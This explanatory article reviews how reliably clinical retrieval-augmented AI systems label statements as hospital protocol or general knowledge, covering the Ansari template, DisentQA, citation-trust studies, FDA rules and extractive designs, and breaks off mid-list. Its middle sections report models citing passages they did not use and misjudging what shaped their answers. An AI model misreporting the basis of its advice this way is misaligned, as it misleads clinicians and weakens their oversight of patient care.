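# Prompts that ask medical AI to separate hospital sources from general knowledge, and how reliable the labels are

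## The prompt template and what it asks of the model

In a clinical question-answering system, a large language model writes answers to questions that doctors or nurses type in ordinary language. Its training covers a good deal of medicine but not the internal rules of a particular hospital, such as which fluid chart the children's ward uses or whom the night staff must call. Software therefore searches the hospital's own documents for relevant passages and places them in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This technique, which dates from 2020, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the passages are called the retrieved context.

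Hospitals already use AI systems that combine their own documents with medical literature. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Brussels university hospital that draws on patient data, internal and regional clinical documents and medical literature. After the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 people used it over five months. OpenAI (2026) sells a product that combines a hospital's approved policies with published research, and lists Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai among the institutions adopting it.

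Answers from these systems can mix restatements of the hospital's documents with general knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can state without being given a passage (research papers call it parametric knowledge). The two look alike on the screen. One remedy is to have the model label the source of what it writes and point out what is missing. *Lightweight Clinical Decision Support System using QLoRA-Fine-Tuned LLMs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ansari, Khan and colleagues, 2025) includes a short prompt template with both instructions.

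### From documents to a prompt

In Ansari and colleagues' design, the document collection holds clinical guidelines, treatment protocols, departmental procedures, drug lists, research publications and de-identified patient records. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks of about 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and stores the document's type, date and department with each chunk. A separate neural network, the embedding model, then converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

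When a clinician types a question, the embedding model converts it to numbers too, and the software scores each chunk by how closely its numbers match the question's. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable system that searches 300 guidelines from the United Kingdom's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). In its example, the question is about dissolving a clot in a deep vein through a catheter. The guideline section on that treatment scores 0.95, and a section on hormone replacement therapy scores 0.15.

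Searching by meaning can miss an exact drug name or a rare medical term. Both teams therefore add a keyword search, which ranks chunks higher if they contain the question's rarer words, and merge the two rankings. Lewis and colleagues also use a slower model to compare the top fifteen candidates directly with the question and reorder them. In a test of 7,901 queries over 10,195 chunks, their full search ranked the right chunk first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because a language model wrote each query from the chunk that the search had to find.

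A program next fills in a template with standing instructions, the clinician's question and the best chunks (typically five to ten in Ansari and colleagues' design), and sends the whole text to the language model. The model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on both the whole prompt and what the model learned in training, and no step attaches an origin to a sentence. The search software records exactly which chunks went into the prompt, but not which of them, if any, shaped a given line of the answer. If the answer contains the words "according to the hospital protocol", the model generated them the same way as the rest.

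A model can produce a lot of sound medical information without any passages. Lewis and colleagues asked several models seventy guideline questions, with and without retrieval, and had another model judge whether the source text supported the claims in each answer. On a scale where 1 means full support, GPT-4.1 scored 0.993 with passages and 0.596 without them. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 0.995 with passages and 0.348 without them. The lower scores support using retrieval, but more than half of what GPT-4.1 wrote from general knowledge still agreed with guideline text it had not received. A correct sentence in a RAG answer could therefore often have come from either the passages or the model's general knowledge.

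### The five instructions

Ansari and colleagues' template opens by telling the model that it is a medical assistant working from hospital guidelines and medical knowledge, which permits it to use both sources. Five numbered instructions follow, then slots for the question and the retrieved passages.

"Consider the retrieved context carefully" is the vaguest of the five instructions, but a tester could still check it. If the search returns the right page and the answer contradicts or ignores it, the model has failed to follow this instruction, whatever else it gets right.

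The instruction "Prioritize hospital-specific protocols when available" applies when a hospital's protocol conflicts with general medical knowledge. For example, if a hospital gives fluids on a different schedule from the one in textbooks, the model should follow the hospital's schedule. To do so, it has to distinguish the protocol from other material the search may return, such as a research article from the same database, and use the protocol instead of the textbook schedule it would otherwise have written. The instruction does not require the model to tell the clinician that the schedules differ.

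The request for source labels reads "Clearly indicate when information comes from general knowledge vs. retrieved context." Ansari and colleagues do not specify whether to label each sentence, each paragraph or the whole answer. They also do not say how to label a sentence that draws on both sources, such as one that takes a dosing rule from the protocol and explains it with textbook physiology. Most awkwardly, they do not define "comes from", which can mean two different things.

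The instruction "Identify any information gaps requiring additional clarification" calls for a statement that something needed for the answer is missing, here called a gap flag. The question may omit it, as when a clinician asks about a dose without giving the child's weight, or the documents may, as when the retrieved pages cover only the first hours of treatment. Gaps in the documents are probably harder to flag, because the model can usually fill them with something plausible from general knowledge. Lewis and colleagues' system is supposed to refuse questions that the guidelines do not cover, but they acknowledge that they did not test whether it does.

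The last instruction is to present the answer in a clinically relevant way, but a terse answer suited to a busy ward leaves little room for labels and caveats.

These are separate tasks, and a model can succeed at one and fail at another. It might correctly prioritize the hospital's fluid schedule but mislabel it as standard practice. It might label every sentence correctly but still recommend the textbook schedule. It might also do both correctly but fail to mention that the retrieved pages contain nothing about discharge. A test of medical correctness would catch only some of these failures, and a high score on it would not show that the labels or gap flags are reliable.

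Other published prompts avoid the labelling task, in most cases by restricting what the model may use. Lewis and colleagues forbid their models to add anything from outside the supplied guidelines, and prescribe a fixed sentence for cases where no relevant guideline is found. If the model obeys, every statement has the same kind of source and labels would be redundant, but the system cannot answer questions the guidelines don't cover. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* gives developers sample wording for a similar documents-only prompt and for one that lets the model add some of its own knowledge when it is confident. The second prompt does not ask the model to mark these additions. The prompt in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), written for a system that searches the British health service's web pages on medical conditions, tells the model to ask patients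 follow-up questions and admit when it does not know, but does not ask for source labels either. Of these four, only the template of Ansari and colleagues both allows general knowledge and asks the model to show where it used it.

### What Ansari and colleagues built and tested

Ansari and colleagues' system runs on Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The Brussels hospital's model has 235 billion. Ansari and colleagues chose a small model so that hospitals with modest computers could run it. They then fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on 26,412 medical question-answer pairs from two existing collections, one drawn from the medical encyclopedia WikiDoc and the other from websites of the US National Institutes of Health.

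The fine-tuning method, QLoRA, reduces the computing resources needed for training. It stores the model's original weights at reduced precision and freezes them. A layer that would normally multiply its input by a weight matrix W instead multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W. Training adjusts only B and A, about 2.4 million numbers in total across the model. One pass through the data took 95 minutes on a single graphics card.

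Ansari and colleagues then scored the model on multiple-choice exams. On MedMCQA, a large set of questions from medical entrance exams, accuracy rose from 50.9% for the original model to 56.39% for the fine-tuned one. They also tested both models on seven medical and biological subjects from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Scores rose in five subjects, with gains ranging from almost nothing in professional medicine (74.26% to 74.63%) to about eight points in college biology (70.83% to 78.74%). Scores fell in college medicine (58.38% to 56.07%) and medical genetics (74% to 71%).

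The exam scores don't test the template, because exam questions come with no hospital protocol to prioritize and no sources to separate. The scores compare a fine-tuned model with its original, so they measure a modest change in general knowledge. Ansari and colleagues state in their abstract that retrieval significantly improves accuracy, but they report no measured comparison of answers with and without it. They also report no test of whether the labels were accurate or whether the model flagged gaps. They describe no training examples that contained retrieved passages or source labels, so the model's ability to follow the template's instructions presumably depends on how well it followed instructions before fine-tuning.

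Ansari and colleagues illustrate how the system should behave with one example. A clinician asks for the hospital's protocol on diabetic ketoacidosis in children, an emergency in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. Without retrieval, they write, the system gives a generic protocol that conflicts with the hospital's own rules on fluids and monitoring. With retrieval, it accurately cites the hospital's protocol, including its insulin calculations and criteria for transfer to intensive care, and credits guidelines that the paediatric endocrinology department updated in June 2023. Ansari and colleagues do not print the answer or the protocol, name the hospital, or count how often the system gets such a question right. The example also covers only part of the template, since the ideal answer includes no sentence marked as general knowledge and no gap flag.

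### Two meanings of "comes from"

If the model printed an answer with the label "hospital protocol" beside one of its sentences, a clinician could interpret that label in two ways.

A label attributing a sentence to the hospital's protocol can mean that the protocol supports the sentence, so a reader could verify it there. It can also mean that the sentence depends on the protocol, so the model would rarely have written it without that passage in the prompt. Anyone with the document can check support, but checking dependence takes an experiment called the removal test. A tester removes the passage from the prompt, asks the same question again and sees whether the answer changes. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, the tester has to repeat the question several times with and without the passage. If two retrieved passages contain the same rule, the tester has to remove both, since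 removing only one may change nothing.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple question to show that a citation can be correct without being faithful. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that supports the answer. The model may have used the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from general knowledge and then cited the document because it agreed. The paper calls the second case post-rationalization, and the output looks the same either way. It counts a citation as faithful only if the search had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected what the model wrote.

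Lewis and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the share of an answer that the source text supports, so their score of 0.995 measures only that support. Wallat and colleagues call this property "correctness" and reserve "faithfulness" for citations that also meet the causal condition. A system that scores close to 1 under the first definition could therefore still score badly under the second.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) treats this distinction more formally. A corroborative attribution compares the content of a statement with that of a source, so it remains valid whichever model produced the statement. A contributive attribution compares the model's output with what the model would have produced under different conditions. The paper defines contributive attribution for training data, but the same logic applies to passages in a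 prompt. Support is a relation between two texts, so comparing a passage with a statement does not show whether a particular model's behaviour depended on the passage.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a model citing a passage it had not used. The model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of an unrelated plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt and still supported the claim. Experiments on general questions suggest that models are often wrong about what their answers depended on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that one model, Qwen3-8B, was near chance at reporting whether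 a suggestion had influenced its answer.

A clinician has reason to care both whether the answer states the hospital's rule correctly (support) and whether the system is following the hospital's documents or currently just happens to agree with them (dependence). If the department revises its protocol next month, a sentence that depended on the old text should change too, but one that the model would have written anyway may stay the same and still be labelled as hospital protocol.

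### A worked example

The ketoacidosis question can illustrate these possibilities in one answer. The protocol and answer below are invented and are not medical advice. Suppose the search returns a single passage with three rules: staff page the on-call endocrinologist before starting insulin, start fluids before insulin, and keep a second cannula free for blood samples. The passage doesn't mention intensive care. The model writes four sentences and labels each one. Suppose a tester has also run the removal test, with the results shown in the fourth column.

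| Sentence in the answer | Model's label | Does the passage support it? | Does it depend on the passage? | Verdict on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page the on-call endocrinologist before starting insulin. | Hospital protocol | Yes | Yes | Right in both senses |
| Start fluids before insulin. | Hospital protocol | Yes | No, the model gives this advice anyway | Right about support, wrong about dependence |
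| Transfer the child to intensive care if drowsiness worsens. | Hospital protocol | No | No | Wrong in both senses |
| Keep a second cannula free for blood samples. | General knowledge | Yes | Yes | Wrong in both senses |

The cannula sentence is an omission, meaning that it fails to credit a source the answer depended on. A nurse who sees the local rule labelled "general knowledge" may treat the free cannula as optional. The intensive-care sentence presents ordinary medical advice as the hospital's policy, which is false attribution, or crediting a source the answer did not depend on. A clinician with the protocol open could catch either mistake in a minute by looking for the rule in the text.

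She could not catch the problem with the fluids sentence that way, because the rule is in the protocol, as labelled. Only the removal test shows that the model would have given the same advice without it. Whether the label is an error depends on what the reader uses it for. It is enough for someone who only needs to verify the advice, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a sign that the system reads and follows local documents. They will find out only when the protocol and the textbook differ.

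The intensive-care sentence also breaks the instruction on gaps. The retrieved passage had no transfer criteria, and the model filled in plausible ones. A better answer would have told the clinician that the criteria were missing from the retrieved text, then given the general rule labeled "general knowledge".

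## The case for asking a model to label its sources

Hospitals write standard operating procedures to adapt national guidelines to their own resources and standards of care. A clinician who asks how her ward treats diabetic ketoacidosis needs the local procedure. She may also want something the procedure leaves out, such as why a child's potassium falls once insulin starts. Supporters of source labels want the model to give her both in one answer and label each statement, so that she knows whether to look it up in the procedure or weigh it against her own training.

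Developers of these systems give similar reasons for showing sources. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for programmers, says the purpose of citations is to build trust and help readers check an answer. Griot and colleagues' Brussels assistant lists the sources it consulted with every answer, and clinical references open in a window inside the record system so that doctors can check them without leaving the patient's file. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (2026), a benchmarking study, counts verifiable citations as a clear advantage of specialized medical systems over general ones.

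### How much of an answer goes beyond the documents

Labels matter mainly because models may not keep to the passages they receive. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) found that models went beyond them, at least when the prompt was loosely worded. They had GPT-4o break 200 Wikipedia articles into sentences that each stated a single fact. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences and the prompt "With this information, tell me about", followed by the topic. They then split each answer in the same way and used an automatic checker to score whether the supplied sentences supported each sentence of the answer.

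When the models were given 30 or more sentences, that text supported about 67% of the average answer, and the rest went beyond it. GPT-4o matched the average, while Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, went beyond the text in about half of its sentences. In one example, GPT-4o received four sentences about the Boeing 717, covering its engines and seating layout, and added that the aircraft holds up to 117 passengers. A similar addition to an answer about a hospital's fluid protocol would be a number that isn't in the protocol.

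Tao and colleagues call the unsupported third "parametric knowledge", but their checker tested whether the supplied text supported a sentence, not whether the model had relied on that text. They chose Wikipedia because the models had probably trained on it, so many of the supported sentences could also have come from training, and the share of general knowledge may be higher than a third. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the topics were encyclopedic, so the figure is a poor guide to what a current model would do with a hospital protocol. The models also left out part of the text they received and drew mostly on the first half of longer texts, and labels on the sentences a model writes cannot reveal a rule it skipped.

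Tao and colleagues then tried a stricter prompt on twenty of the topics, telling the models to use only the provided context. Very little outside material remained. Hospitals could therefore forbid general knowledge altogether instead of asking for labels.

### What a documents-only rule gives up

The stricter prompt has drawbacks. Google warns in its *Gemini 3 prompting guide* that a blanket instruction such as "do not infer" can make the model fail at basic arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. For example, if a protocol gives a fluid rate per kilogram and a clinician enters a child's weight, the model has to multiply the two, because the protocol does not contain the result. Google suggests permitting calculation and deduction from the text while still excluding outside information.

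That fix lets the model do the arithmetic again, but the model still cannot explain the falling potassium or offer ordinary medical advice where the protocol stops. In the invented example above, the retrieved passage had no criteria for transfer to intensive care. A documents-only system could report only that the criteria were missing. A system with labels could add the general rule and mark it as general, which is more useful to a clinician treating a drowsy child at night. The labels also show her which sentences are credited to the protocol, so she knows which ones to look up there.

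This is a good argument if the labels are right. If they are wrong, she may be worse off than with the documents-only system, because she could mistake a textbook rule for hospital policy and stop looking.

### DisentQA: one model, two answers

The idea of separating the two sources within a model's output is older than most clinical chatbots. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained a single model to answer each question twice, first from a supplied passage (the contextual answer) and then from what it had learned before (the parametric answer). They used T5, a Google language model, in versions of up to 11 billion parameters, and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with passages that answer them.

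Ordinary question-answer pairs could not teach this separation. When the passage is accurate, the answer from the passage and the answer from the model's own knowledge are usually the same, so a model can do well by writing one answer twice. Neeman and colleagues therefore paired the questions with four kinds of context, shown here for the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania.

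| Context | Passage supplied | Contextual answer to learn | Parametric answer to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The original passage, about Ukraine's borders | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Counterfactual | The same passage with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Nothing | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | An unrelated passage about a Hindu epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

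The counterfactual examples train the model to follow the passage in the first answer and ignore it in the second. The empty and random examples train it to say when the passage has no answer, instead of giving a first answer from memory. The training set had about 31,000 counterfactual examples and about 85,000 of each other kind.

The test used 1,365 questions with altered passages, where the two answers should differ. A model trained on all four kinds of context gave identical answers in 18.46% of cases. This rose to 92.45% for a model trained without the empty and random examples, and to 99.71% for one trained without the counterfactual examples. Both of these models had still learned the format and filled in both slots each time.

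Full training also made the contextual answers follow the passage more closely. They matched the altered text 84.91% of the time, against 66.81% for a model trained in the usual way to give one answer. Given an unrelated passage, the fully trained model wrote "unanswerable" in 99.49% of cases, against 35.60% for the version trained without counterfactual examples. Accuracy on unaltered passages fell by about one percentage point.

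So the separation came from training on particular examples, not from the two-part output format. Ansari and colleagues' template only requests separation, and they describe no training for it. Other clinical systems depend on requests too. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (2026) describes German rheumatology chatbots that run on GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so only retrieval and the prompt control their behaviour. Requests may still work despite the DisentQA result, because current models have had far more training in following instructions than T5 had. Some newer work also trains models specifically to label accurately.

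Even the fully trained model separated its sources imperfectly. The parametric answer should come only from earlier learning, so the passage should not affect it. But that answer was correct 31.14% of the time with an empty context and 74.87% of the time with the original passage. The parametric answer therefore changed when the passage was present for at least 43% of the questions, which fails the removal test. The training partly explains this, since the factual examples trained the model to write the same answer in both slots. In one test case, an altered passage named Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, and the model named Remak in both answers.

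Hospital questions would probably be harder. The method for altering passages works only when the answer is a name, such as a person or a country, but a hospital protocol is more likely to differ from a textbook in a dose or the order of steps. Neeman and colleagues always supplied either the right passage or a plainly irrelevant one. A hospital search can return the adult ketoacidosis protocol for a question about a child, and a model could mistake that for an answer much more easily than it could an irrelevant passage.

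### Wordings now in use

The instructions developers give today fall roughly into four types. In the table, a clinician asks whether to give fluids or insulin first and when to transfer the child. The retrieved passage covers only the first question. The answers are invented and are not medical advice.

| Instruction | Answer the clinician might read |
|---|---|
| Documents only | Start fluids before insulin. The documents give no transfer criteria. |
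| Documents first, general knowledge allowed | Start fluids before insulin. Transfer the child if drowsiness worsens. |
| Documents first, general knowledge labelled | Start fluids before insulin (hospital protocol). Transfer the child if drowsiness worsens (general knowledge; the protocol passage gives no criteria). |
| Two separate answers | Hospital documents: start fluids before insulin; no transfer criteria found. General knowledge: start fluids before insulin; transfer the child if drowsiness worsens. |

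The developers' guides mostly suggest wordings that restrict the model to the supplied documents. Anthropic, in *Reduce hallucinations*, advises telling the model to use the provided documents "and not its general knowledge", much as Lewis and colleagues do. Google's strictest example describes a "strictly grounded assistant" that may not even use common sense and must treat anything the text does not mention as completely untruthful. Google offers it for cases where the supplied text contradicts the real world. It would be a bad fit for a ward, because the model would have to treat a child's allergy as untrue if the fluid protocol it was given did not mention allergies. OpenAI is more careful in *Using GPT-5.5*, which warns developers that missing evidence should not automatically turn into a factual "no".

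The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* doesn't ask the model to label its sources when an answer mixes documents with general knowledge. The closest advice in these guides is in *Using GPT-5.5*, which recommends distinguishing sourced facts from creative wording when drafting slides and summaries, and using "clearly labeled assumptions" where support is thin. That advice is for business writing, and it concerns assumptions more than established medical facts. OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no wording for the choice between documents and general knowledge, so a hospital has to write its own or borrow from an older guide.

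The two-answer format comes from Neeman and colleagues, who imagined a system reporting one answer "According to this external source" and another from its parametric knowledge. None of the developers' guides includes it. Its advantage over sentence labels is that the model never has to decide how to label a sentence that draws on both sources. It also makes any disagreement easy to see, but when the sources agree, the clinician has to read the same information twice.

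Many systems ask for citations instead, which label only the claims taken from a source. OpenAI's citation guide tells the model to cite only sources that directly support the text. It recommends citing a paragraph or block, since citing a whole document is imprecise and citing exact lines is harder for the model. For long documents, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests tying claims to named sections. Either method shows a clinician where to look. But a sentence without a citation may be general knowledge, or it may be a hospital rule that the model failed to cite. Anthropic suggests having the model draft the answer, search for a quotation to support each claim, and replace any claim that lacks one with empty brackets. The brackets show that something is missing, but the clinician loses any correct and useful claims that were removed.

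The position of the instruction may also matter. Google advises putting restrictions at the end of the prompt, because Gemini 3 may drop them if they come too early. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 performed best with instructions both before and after a long context, and that instructions given only once worked better before it than after. Ansari and colleagues put their instructions before the passages. A hospital that changes models may therefore have to test the template again, even if the wording stays the same.

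It is easy to get a model to produce references. *Trust, truth and transparency* (2026) tested nine chatbots on surgical information. Four gave no references until the prompt asked for them, and then all nine did. A request can change what an answer looks like, but it doesn't ensure that the references or labels are accurate.

### Whether readers check

The case for labels assumes that a clinician who sees "hospital protocol" will check the protocol when it matters, but the evidence on citations is discouraging.

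Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT generated the answers, which had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

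Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with relevant citations more than those with random ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.77%. The software counted a check when someone moved the mouse to a citation, which displayed the web address. How many people went on to read the page is unknown, but it was presumably fewer.

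Participants who checked the citations also reported lower trust. They may have found something wrong, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as Ding and colleagues favour. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Even the relevant citations were pages that a search engine found after ChatGPT had written its answer, so they raised trust without having shaped the answer.

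These were members of the public asking whatever they liked, with no patient at stake, and doctors may be more careful. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) studied five physicians at an Israeli teaching hospital who brought 50 real clinical dilemmas. For half of the dilemmas, the physicians themselves questioned GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and the medical system OpenEvidence. For the other half, they rated answers without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written them. Researchers separately checked whether the cited papers existed and were relevant.

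The physicians' satisfaction did not track the accuracy or relevance of the citations. Ben Shitrit and colleagues conclude that satisfaction alone may be an unreliable way to validate such tools. The evidence for this is limited because only five physicians took part, and they rated qualities such as clarity and length along with reliability. Most of the models' citations were also relevant (99% in the first stage and 86% in the second), so the physicians had few irrelevant ones to react to. The study did not measure how often they opened a source.

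Both studies looked at citations, and they suggest that a "hospital protocol" label will make many readers more confident without making them open the protocol. A "general knowledge" label could well have the opposite effect, since it signals that no document supports the sentence, but neither study tested that. Screen design may also discourage checking. In the Brussels assistant, the list of sources starts out collapsed beneath the answer, so a doctor has to click even to see the titles. For readers who don't click, the benefit of a label depends almost entirely on whether it is correct.

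### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

US regulation also relies on clinicians being able to check software's output. A 2016 law excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version was issued on January 29, 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software that meets all the legal criteria is not regulated as a device, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) by the law firm Cooley.

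The relevant criterion is the fourth. The statute, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, requires that the software be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. Another firm, Frier Levitt, lists the disclosures the FDA recommends: the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These describe the product as a whole and would not show where a particular sentence came from. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should give the clinician relevant patient-specific information and other knowns and unknowns, which is close to what a gap flag does.

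Source labels fit the spirit of this criterion, but the guidance leaves open whether a model's own label is enough. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not address AI. A label that leads to the right page of the protocol helps a clinician review the basis of a recommendation. A "general knowledge" label only shows her that she has no page to check. A developer who wants to stay outside device regulation may therefore find a documents-only prompt easier to defend.

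Labels may also have little effect on the legal status of software meant for emergencies. According to Covington, the FDA holds that software intended for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, but it has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how far the software automates the decision. Treating a child with ketoacidosis could easily count as time-critical, in which case the FDA might regulate the software as a device even if every sentence were accurately labeled.

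## The case for separating the sources outside the model

Critics object that the model generates source labels just as it generates the rest of its text, so somebody has to check them too. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, call models' explanations of their own answers unreliable and argue that a question-answering system should guarantee that readers can trace its answers completely.

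The software around the model can do part of the source separation on its own. It stores the protocol, logs which passages went into each prompt and can compare two texts word for word. A hospital could use it to limit what the model can draw on or print, so that a statement has only one possible source, or to check each statement after the model writes it.

### Selecting lines instead of writing sentences

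The strictest designs don't let the model write any of the answer. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested one such design on guidelines from University College London Hospital (UCLH), Somerset NHS Foundation Trust and NICE. The model first receives the clinician's question and a list of guideline topics, and picks one topic. The software then numbers every line of that guideline and sends it to the model with the question. The model replies with line numbers, such as 12–18, and the software prints those lines.

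The program prints the answer from the file, so every word of the answer is in the guideline. A copied line also "comes from" the guideline in both senses, because the guideline supports it and the system could not have printed it if the guideline didn't contain it. If the hospital revises the rule and updates the file, the printed line changes too.

The UCLH test used 96 questions that clinicians wrote about acute care, including when to discuss a ketoacidosis patient with intensive care. The UCLH guidelines averaged 746 words. The Somerset test had 50 questions, mostly about cancer emergencies, and its guidelines were about 3,150 words long. For NICE, a language model wrote 500 questions and experts reviewed them. The NICE guidelines averaged 5,224 words.

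Ive and colleagues compared line selection with three other methods. In the table, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the output, and precision is the share of the output's words that appeared in the reference answer. The UCLH figures are for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that a hospital can run itself, and the NICE figures are for GPT-5-mini.

| Method | UCLH recall | UCLH precision | UCLH length (words) | NICE recall | NICE precision | NICE length (words) |
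|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model selects line numbers | 0.94 | 0.54 | 109 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 441 |
| Model copies out relevant sentences | 0.83 | 0.79 | 45 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 69 |
| Model copies the smallest safe set of sentences | 0.80 | 0.74 | 45 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 91 |
| Model drafts an answer from general knowledge, then copies guideline sentences | 0.87 | 0.42 | 118 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 193 |

Line selection left out the least, but it printed much unneeded text because the model was instructed to include any line it was unsure about. The NICE reference answers averaged 28 words, so a clinician given a 441-word output still has to do much of the searching. The UCLH comparison probably overstates how well line selection works, because clinicians had assembled those reference answers from guideline lines. In Somerset, where clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words, its recall was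 0.57.

Three of the study's clinicians also rated the 96 UCLH answers against the original guidelines. They judged 95.8% of the line-selection answers relevant and 62.5% "just right" in completeness, and found no major omissions in them. When the model had to choose the smallest safe set, 16.7% of answers had a major omission.

Copying guarantees that the wording is accurate, but the model can still choose the wrong text. Under the prompt for the first step, it must pick the closest topic even if none fits, so a question that the hospital's documents don't cover would still get genuine hospital text, but from the wrong guideline. The study also left out tables and flowcharts, so one answer about discharging patients with a kidney stone lacked the criterion on the stone's size and position, which was in a separate table.

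Kovács and colleagues allow the model a little more freedom in their system for answering questions about patient records. A model selects relevant sentences from the record and drafts a template with an introductory line, and a program inserts the selected sentences word for word. The system scored 42.0% overall in a competition, against 30.7% for the organizers' system, but it missed more than four in ten of the sentences that annotators considered essential. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the template can introduce errors, and their sample answer contains one. It presents a copied sentence about how well the wound was healing as one of the reasons for an emergency operation on a ruptured aorta. The system also had to rewrite some answers to meet the competition's 75-word limit, so those answers were no longer exact copies.

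A third option lets the model write freely but requires an exact quotation for every claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen models to do this with four American guidelines. A program can check that each quotation appears in the source, but this doesn't show that the quotation supports the model's claim. Most models did well on the program's check, and Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims. But a judge model found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In one case the model advised a pregnant patient to start aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, and the quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. GPT-5-mini did best, with full support for 78.3% of its claims. Much of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the sections the models had received, so many of these claims were sound but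 hard to verify from the quotation.

### Asking the question twice

A hospital can also have the software send each question to the model in two separate calls. One call includes the retrieved passages and an instruction to use nothing else, and the other contains only the question. The software shows the clinician both answers side by side under headings it adds, so the model does not have to label anything.

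The model never received the retrieved passages when it wrote the answer without documents, so that answer cannot depend on them. DisentQA could not guarantee this independence because it generated both answers in one pass.

The source of the answer written with documents is less certain. Software can withhold a document from a model but not what the model learned in training, and the model may use some of that knowledge despite the instruction. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) faced this problem in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* when building examples to train a source detector. They made only one source available at a time, which required extensive tests of what the model could already answer. A hospital could hardly repeat those tests for every question, but it could use line selection for the call with documents. Both halves of the screen would then have a known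 source.

JuniorDoc, the method from Ive and colleagues in the last row of the table, also uses two calls. In the first, the model answers from memory in the role of a junior doctor. In the second, it receives that draft together with the guideline and copies out guideline sentences that support, correct or add to the draft. The clinician sees only the copied sentences. The draft seems to help the model find relevant text in long documents. On the NICE guidelines, JuniorDoc with DeepSeek-V3 recovered 96% of the medical terms in the reference answers using 147 words, while line selection recovered 91% using 223. However, the draft also influences which sentences the clinician sees. To show the two sources side by side without one influencing the other, neither call should receive the other's output.

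The extra call takes little compute because its prompt contains no passages. The larger drawback is that the clinician has to read and combine two answers. A model may also answer better when it can use both sources together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical exam questions in *From Retrieval to Generation*. Their system retrieves passages from textbooks and Wikipedia, has one model write background documents to fill the gaps, and gives a selection of both to a second model, which answers the question. On MedQA, a set of US exam questions, the second model scored 62.4% with no documents, 63.5% with only retrieved passages, 72.9% with only generated documents, and 75.6% with both.

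Showing the two sources separately could therefore lower accuracy, though only by 2.7 points compared with the generated documents alone. The small benefit from retrieval is weak evidence about hospitals, because exam questions do not depend on local rules. The second answer is also a useful safeguard. *PAIRS* (2025), a paper on general question answering, describes a model correctly answering a simple comparison of birth dates from general knowledge, and warns that incomplete retrieved text can mislead a model on such questions.

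### Checking each statement after the model writes it

Hospitals that want one readable answer can let the model write it and then check the result. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does this in three stages.

1. The model answers from all the retrieved passages and cites them by number. The software splits the answer into statements and passes each one, with the passages it cites, to an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. The software discards any statement that fails.
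2. The main model considers each passage separately and decides whether it is useful. If so, the model writes an answer from that passage alone. The entailment model checks these statements too, and the software attaches the passage's number to the ones that pass.
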